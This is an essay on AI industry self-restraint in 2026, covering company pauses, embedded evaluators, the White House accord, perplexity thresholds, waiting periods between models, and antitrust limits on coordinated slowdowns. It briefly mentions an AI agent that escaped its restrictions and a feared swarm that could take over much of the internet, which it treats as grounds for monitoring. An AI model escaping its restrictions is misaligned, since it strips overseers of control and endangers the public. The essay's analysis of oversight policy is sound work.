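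These pauses are the best evidence that an AI developer will sometimes slow down while its rivals carry on. But they followed incidents that directly threatened the companies, which faced angry victims and investigations in Washington. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had likewise done more to prevent accidents than pollution. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

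### Evaluators with office badges

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI released Astra. Pachocki hoped it would become common for labs to slow down voluntarily while the industry lacked shared safety standards.

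Six days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a plan for slowing down. He wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

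His plan began with outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which he thought would require government help. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone followed.

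Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised the same. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk also said he agreed with Amodei, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, but agreeing with an essay does not commit a company to anything. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

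The evaluators have had some effect. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff, and in November they estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic had just called for slower progress, so it would probably not have chosen to publicize this finding.

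The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Military inspectors faced the same problem in missile plants. An insurer and a federal regulator backed INPO's visiting teams at nuclear plants, whereas evaluators at AI companies can report a problem but can't make the company stop.

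### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, use an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force and sets no limit on how fast the companies may improve their models.

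The accord still covered some developers that had not matched Anthropic's promise, including Google and Meta. It also provided a basis for later proposals. Altman cited the companies' agreement to develop safety standards when he backed a common limit on AI development in November. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

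### A limit measured by perplexity

Companies that want to agree on a limit first have to agree on what to measure. On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

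log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely options. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

OpenAI published some of its scores on a sample of computer code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* report the figures in the first two columns below. The other two numerical columns follow from the formula if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. "Typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens.

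| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% | New abilities expected, nobody knows which |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain prediction score until they can monitor AI behaviour better. The milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Later limits would be set the same way. He thought this was urgent because AI could help researchers find major improvements in training as soon as 2027, and monitoring is likely to advance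 more slowly.

Mint's *Explained* quotes him admitting that the measure has serious weaknesses. Companies test on different text and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a tiny gain in prediction could mean a large gain in ability.

He also admits that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. This matters most for a limit, because perplexity misses improvements from later stages, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though they came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's score, the limit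 would have allowed most of the progress that OpenAI made by late 2025. Japan exploited a similar gap in the London naval treaty with its overloaded torpedo boats.

Pachocki therefore wanted to combine perplexity with other tests. Perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it reflects better training methods, which let a developer do more with the same chips. But OpenAI measured perplexity on private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. A shared limit would need common test material that no company had trained on, and someone to make sure each company submitted its best model.

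Publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, which put the company at a modest disadvantage. Reportedly, no other developer had agreed to a limit when Pachocki made his proposal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports doubts from researchers at Google DeepMind and from Microsoft's head of AI, who said the companies' scores were not directly comparable. Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date.

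### Two proposals on 30 November

Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They therefore proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

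They also complained that OpenAI had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Like Pachocki, they did not say where the first limit should be. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that they did not say who would check compliance or what the penalty for a breach would be.

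A few hours earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had called for a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain thresholds without comparable progress in safety.

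In June, Amodei had already asked for mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The waiting period was a more specific measure to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. In a hypothetical case, a company needs 180 days to build its next model, each new model halves the time needed for the next, and work stops during the wait.

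| Wait after each model | Days until the sixth model |
|---|---|
| None | 354 |
| 14 days | 424 |
| 60 days | 654 |
| 90 days | 804 |

Without a wait, any number of further models would arrive within 360 days. With a 60-day wait, the company could produce at most about six a year, however good its models became at research. The wait has little effect until the time needed to build each model falls from months to days, when it matters a great deal. In practice the delay would be shorter than in these calculations, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

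Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, with safety research exempt. It also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to align the model better and guard its weights against theft. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow.

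Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller against Anthropic's own speed. If the company is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago and makes no progress for six weeks, it would still make almost 1.8 times the previous year's progress over twelve months.

Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the original November date or the new one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, also found that the company's stock market filing of 26 October had disclosed a delay of more than a month. The filing makes the delay more believable, because lying to investors is illegal, but it also means the essay was publicising a decision that Anthropic had already made. Only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay and which research counts as safety research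 during the 14-day wait.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first.

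### What the companies released meanwhile

Customers saw little sign of a slowdown that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic later paused the general release of some newer models until it could better detect misuse. OpenAI's perplexity chart included a GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

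These releases don't break the promises, since pacing means slower progress and none of the companies had agreed to stop selling new models. But they make the promises hard to judge, because a model released in November may have finished training months earlier, and any effect of a training delay would appear the following year.

At the beginning of December 2026, no binding limit on the pace of AI development was in force. The main promises and proposals compare as follows:

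| Promise or proposal | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to the company | Depends on rivals? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly, from what companies publish | Low | No | Criticism |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | They can see the frameworks, but not a company's willingness to stop | Low until a model becomes too dangerous | Not as signed, but some companies later added conditions | Criticism |
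| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Mostly from its own reports | Potentially very high | Increasingly, until Anthropic dropped it | No penalty |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Mostly from its own reports | Weeks of work | No | No penalty |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Partly, from evaluators' reports | Staff time and some secrecy | No | Evaluators can report it |
| White House accord, 2026 | Partly, through auditors | Modest | No | No legal penalty |
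| Perplexity limits (proposed) | Not yet | High if the limit is strict | Yes | Not specified |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No | At least six weeks | No | No penalty |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Only if evaluators report on it | Up to two weeks per major model | No | No penalty |
| Amodei's legal principles (proposed) | Yes, through official testers | 60 to 90 days per major model, or more | Would bind all US developers | Government could block a model |

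### Can competition reward safety?

Amodei thinks competition can weaken safety but can also improve it, which he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

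Some practices have spread in this way. Other leading companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and within days of Anthropic's commitment, OpenAI promised to admit evaluators. Zuckerberg's example of the delayed Muse model suggests that a company can have its own commercial reasons to hold back a product that isn't ready.

The evidence for the recruiting effect comes from Amodei, though, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Thezvi also objects that when a company races to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, it makes them race too. Amodei accepts the tension, since the strategy works best for the leader but being ahead speeds up everyone else.

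Competition seems to reward safety practices that are visible and require little sacrifice. A safety framework or risk report can attract employees without delaying a product. A long pause in development mostly helps people who are neither customers nor employees, so the company gets little of the benefit.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. But the rise is weak evidence about whether markets value restraint, because funds that follow the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares at that day's close, and investors may have known about the delay since October.

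### When restraint costs market position

The opposite reading is that voluntary restraint ends once it threatens a company's place in the market. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge for cases where it had no significant lead. The company had probably done more than any other to promote such pledges. The conditional clauses follow the same reasoning. Commercial pressure on Anthropic has also grown, because it raised $81 billion in its November listing and now answers to public shareholders.

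Even so, AI developers have sometimes put restraint ahead of their market position. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. OpenAI stopped work on its best models in September while Google and Anthropic continued.

The company could reverse each of these decisions at any time, and each dealt with a specific problem, such as an agent that had escaped its restrictions or a model that hackers could misuse. No company has kept an open-ended promise to stay behind a rival. The record therefore supports only the narrower claim that developers will accept losing weeks or months for their own reasons, but will not commit in advance to losses that depend on how fast others move. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that even non-binding announcements could help if they convince rivals that everyone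 will slow down, but the rivals would need better evidence of each other's pace than they have had so far.

### Promises as drafts of laws

The companies often describe their promises as temporary. Those that signed the 2023 commitments expected laws to replace them, and Amodei calls Anthropic's latest measures first steps towards following the law he has proposed. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

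California has turned one such promise into law. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators could require this partly because companies had shown they could write them. But thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law alongside its own policy, so a company can promise the state less than it promises the public. The law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version with an explanation, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge.

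Promises can also delay a law if politicians treat them as a substitute for it. Trump signed the White House accord while rejecting legal limits on AI, and the companies can point to it when Congress considers stricter rules. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which may have protected the industry's reputation, carried a similar risk.

On balance, the promises have mattered most as preparation for legislation. They have produced rules that a legislature can copy, evaluators with some experience inside the companies, and public statements that a developer would find awkward to contradict when a bill comes up. They have not produced a binding limit on speed. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democratic leaders wanted a bill and would control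 both houses of Congress from January 2027. The bill would still need Trump's acceptance or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

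## Competition law and the charge of self-serving rules

AI developers that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking competition law (called antitrust law in the United States), which protects customers from rivals who agree to compete less. Critics also suspect that the leading AI companies want rules that would protect their own position.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so the courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering their possible benefits. These include price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and limiting output, according to the American law firm Holland & Knight. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors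 by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

It isn't always clear which approach a court will take. In the early 1980s, the body that runs American college sport limited how many football games its members could sell to television. This was a limit on output, but in 1984 the Supreme Court weighed its effects anyway, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules. It then struck the limit down.

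Courts also allow "ancillary" restraints, which limit competition but are needed for a legitimate joint purpose. For example, a baker who sells her shop may promise the buyer not to open another one across the street, as long as the promise goes no further than the sale requires.

Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times what they lost. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month for an AI service, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made the service worth 10 percent less for a year. Each subscriber lost $24 and together they lost $240 million, so the award would be $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible for the slowdown.

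### Findings, tests and a joint cap

If a developer finds a trick that makes several companies' models explain how to build a weapon, it can probably warn its rivals legally. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal commentary published by Mondaq notes that the statement covered technical details such as threat signatures, not output or strategic plans. If the companies also told each other when they planned to release their next models, their legal position would be much weaker.

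A common testing standard would probably fall under the rule of reason, as long as each company still decided for itself what to build and when to release it. But companies can abuse the process of setting standards. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled against the largest steel conduit maker in 1988.

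A joint cap on the pace of development is the riskiest of the three, because it looks like a limit on output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which all developers pause similar work when one company's model fails a safety test. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause could be illegal per se. Felstead thinks a version in which each company signs separately with the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop its rivals' work.

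Firm commitments, mutual checks and penalties for a breach help restraint last, but as Felstead points out, they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Safety may not be a valid defence either. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might treat a monitored AI pause more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product.

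David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, is more optimistic. According to the French technology site Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and count as ancillary restraints. The claim about output fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The claim about ancillary restraints requires a joint project that the slowdown serves. Companies could point to such a project if they tested a new model together and held it back until the tests were finished, but a cap alone would be harder to defend.

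John Bergmayer, legal director of the campaign group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies' own statements have put them in a difficult position. He told Clubic that they could have stressed joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect.

### The carmakers who agreed not to be cleaner

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million, about a billion dollars, for an agreement about diesel emissions technology rather than prices. From 2009 to 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue reduces nitrogen oxide emissions but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and assured each other that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine of about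 €727 million because it had reported the cartel.

The Commission had never before punished a cartel only for holding back technical development, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason. It did not object to some of the companies' other joint work, such as a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks.

The case shows AI developers that rivals can form an illegal cartel by limiting product quality, even if they never discuss prices. A cap on AI would differ from the carmakers' agreement because it would hold back abilities that might endanger the public, not a feature that would have protected it. But a safety agreement could come to resemble the carmakers' if AI companies set a minimum standard and then promised not to exceed it. Customers would then lose the benefit of any company willing to do more. Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the Antitrust Division, told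 Clubic that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could bring charges of manipulating quality.

Companies that agree to do more than the law requires can also face antitrust investigations. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut emissions further than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it several months later without taking action.

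### The dispute since September 2026

When Amodei called for slower development in September, he wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, disagreed. He said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express. Lehane was defending talks about safety, while Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging".

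By October the request had apparently grown. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said at an event in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. He was giving his personal opinion, and said President Trump would set AI policy. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws already covered dangerous and unvetted products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, also under Biden, said companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine collaboration on safety was already legal.

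Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the Antitrust Division, also thought existing law was flexible enough. He offered a meeting to any leading AI developer with a concern and mentioned the 2014 statement on cyber threats as a model.

These officials agree that no exemption is needed, but this leaves the legality of a joint cap unclear. Some cooperation needs no exemption because it is already legal, but officials might also deny a joint cap an exemption because they want it to stay illegal. The Mondaq commentary notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Kanter's argument also omits the companies' main reason for coordinating, which is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

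### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's AI company is now called. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies reduced the value of the subscriptions by agreeing to slow down. According to the complaint, most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. The complaint also cites the statement that employees of rival companies had signed in July.

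The plaintiffs object to what companies agree in private. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they also have no problem with companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The courts have protected such requests since the 1960s, even when rivals lobby together for rules that hurt their competitors.

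To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed to act together. Similar behaviour by several companies is not enough, and an executive who agrees with a rival's essay has not necessarily promised to do anything. Altman wrote that he agreed with the need to "pace the frontier", but his only specific promise that day was to admit outside evaluators. Such vagueness makes these statements weak as safety commitments, but it would help the companies in court. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which is harder because the companies kept releasing new models that autumn.

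SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it and send them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A federal judge refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

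AI companies also face a lawsuit for going too fast. In November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the non-profits rely on the state's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health.

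### Stigler, and Yandle's bootleggers

Ferguson's remark about moats draws on an old idea in economics. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Companies want subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitutes and, above all, barriers to newcomers. Politicians can supply these in return for votes and money. As in Olson's account, the companies organise and their customers don't. Stigler pointed out that the American airline regulator had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

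But seven years after Stigler's article, Congress ended most of the airlines' protection, despite opposition from most of the big carriers. His theory describes a strong tendency, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular rule is captured.

The economist Bruce Yandle, who worked at the FTC, added in 1983 that captured rules often have sincere supporters too. His example was bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close on Sundays.

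Such alliances can shape the details of a rule. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act led regulators to require new coal power plants to install sulphur-removal equipment, even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur eastern coal wanted to keep their customers. A simple limit on sulphur emissions could have given the same protection more cheaply.

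Commercial support alone does not make a rule bad. DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs, and the treaty it backed still protected the ozone layer. In Yandle's terms, AI developers may also be both Baptists and bootleggers. Amodei may sincerely fear a disaster while running a company that would gain from some of the rules he proposes.

### Sacks, Gomez and Karpf

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, opposes both regulation and an exemption. In August he said an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that it would hobble American technology companies, make models wait in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same rules. In September he accused Anthropic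 and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called the exemption request a pretext for a cartel, Clubic reports.

The Indian Express reported that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that if AI is as important as its makers claim, "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write its rules under cover of an antitrust waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with these companies.

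In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic. They would require the whole industry to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and Karpf expects Anthropic to revise them if they get in its way. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and they are backed by heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

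The companies reply that they can't wait for legislation. Amodei argues that developers should set standards while also seeking regulation, because AI is advancing quickly and laws take time. He has long said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare notes. Altman saw no need to wait for a law or an exemption, but he also wrote that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. These replies answer Sacks and Gomez better than they answer Karpf, whose main worry is that companies can withdraw their voluntary commitments.

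### Telling a protective rule from a self-serving one

Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to look at what a rule does. Companies can easily bend a rule they enforce on themselves, particularly if they can dismiss the inspector. Government enforcement is harder to escape, though a government regulator can also serve the industry it oversees, as in Stigler's airline example.

A leading company that supports a limit may be risking its lead or protecting it, depending on the limit's form. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some measure of ability and a follower's score 80. If nobody may go above 110, the follower can catch up. If each may improve by only 10 percent a year, and both do, the scores after five years are about 161 and 129, and the leader's advantage has grown from 20 points to 32.

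Newcomers also have to be able to afford to comply with the rule. A $20 million annual audit takes 0.04 percent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 20 percent at one that earns $100 million. California's AI law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. This protects small companies, but a small company could still build a dangerous model.

| Rule | Who enforces it | Does it bind the leader most? | Can entrants meet it? |
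|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary outside evaluators | Nobody, since companies can withdraw access | Partly, as the leader has the most secrets | Usually |
| Private cap on yearly improvement | The companies | No | They can, but may never catch up |
| Legal cap on ability | Government | Yes | Yes, until they reach the cap |
| Legal tests before release | Government | Only if the most capable models face stricter tests | Depends on the cost and the queue |

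### Four ways to make coordination legal

The Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance. They are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. Agencies can change guidance quickly as the technology changes. But guidance only describes how the agencies intend to use their own powers, so subscribers and state governments could still sue.

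Congress could block those lawsuits with an exemption. It has already given partial protection to joint research. If companies register a venture, courts must apply the rule of reason and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. An exemption for a joint cap would have to go much further, and companies outside the agreement could still exceed the cap. The exemption could also protect ordinary collusion unless it specified what companies may discuss and who must be present when they do.

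Officials could convene the talks, but their presence would not make an agreement legal. In the 1940 *Socony-Vacuum* case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their plan to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress could grant such immunity. Congress has since done so for some purposes. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors that help national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. No one has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI.

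A law that set the limit itself would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring.

| Route | Could it permit a joint cap? | Could customers still sue? | Does it bind companies that refuse to join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Statutory exemption | Yes, if Congress includes pace | No, within its terms | No |
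| Government talks | Only with authority from Congress | Yes, without that authority | No |
| Law binding all firms | The law sets the cap | Not for obeying it | Yes, within its jurisdiction |

Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as slow. Companies could shape the law while Congress writes it, since they are allowed to lobby together. Unlike a private agreement, though, a law would give smaller competitors and the public a chance to object before the limit took effect.
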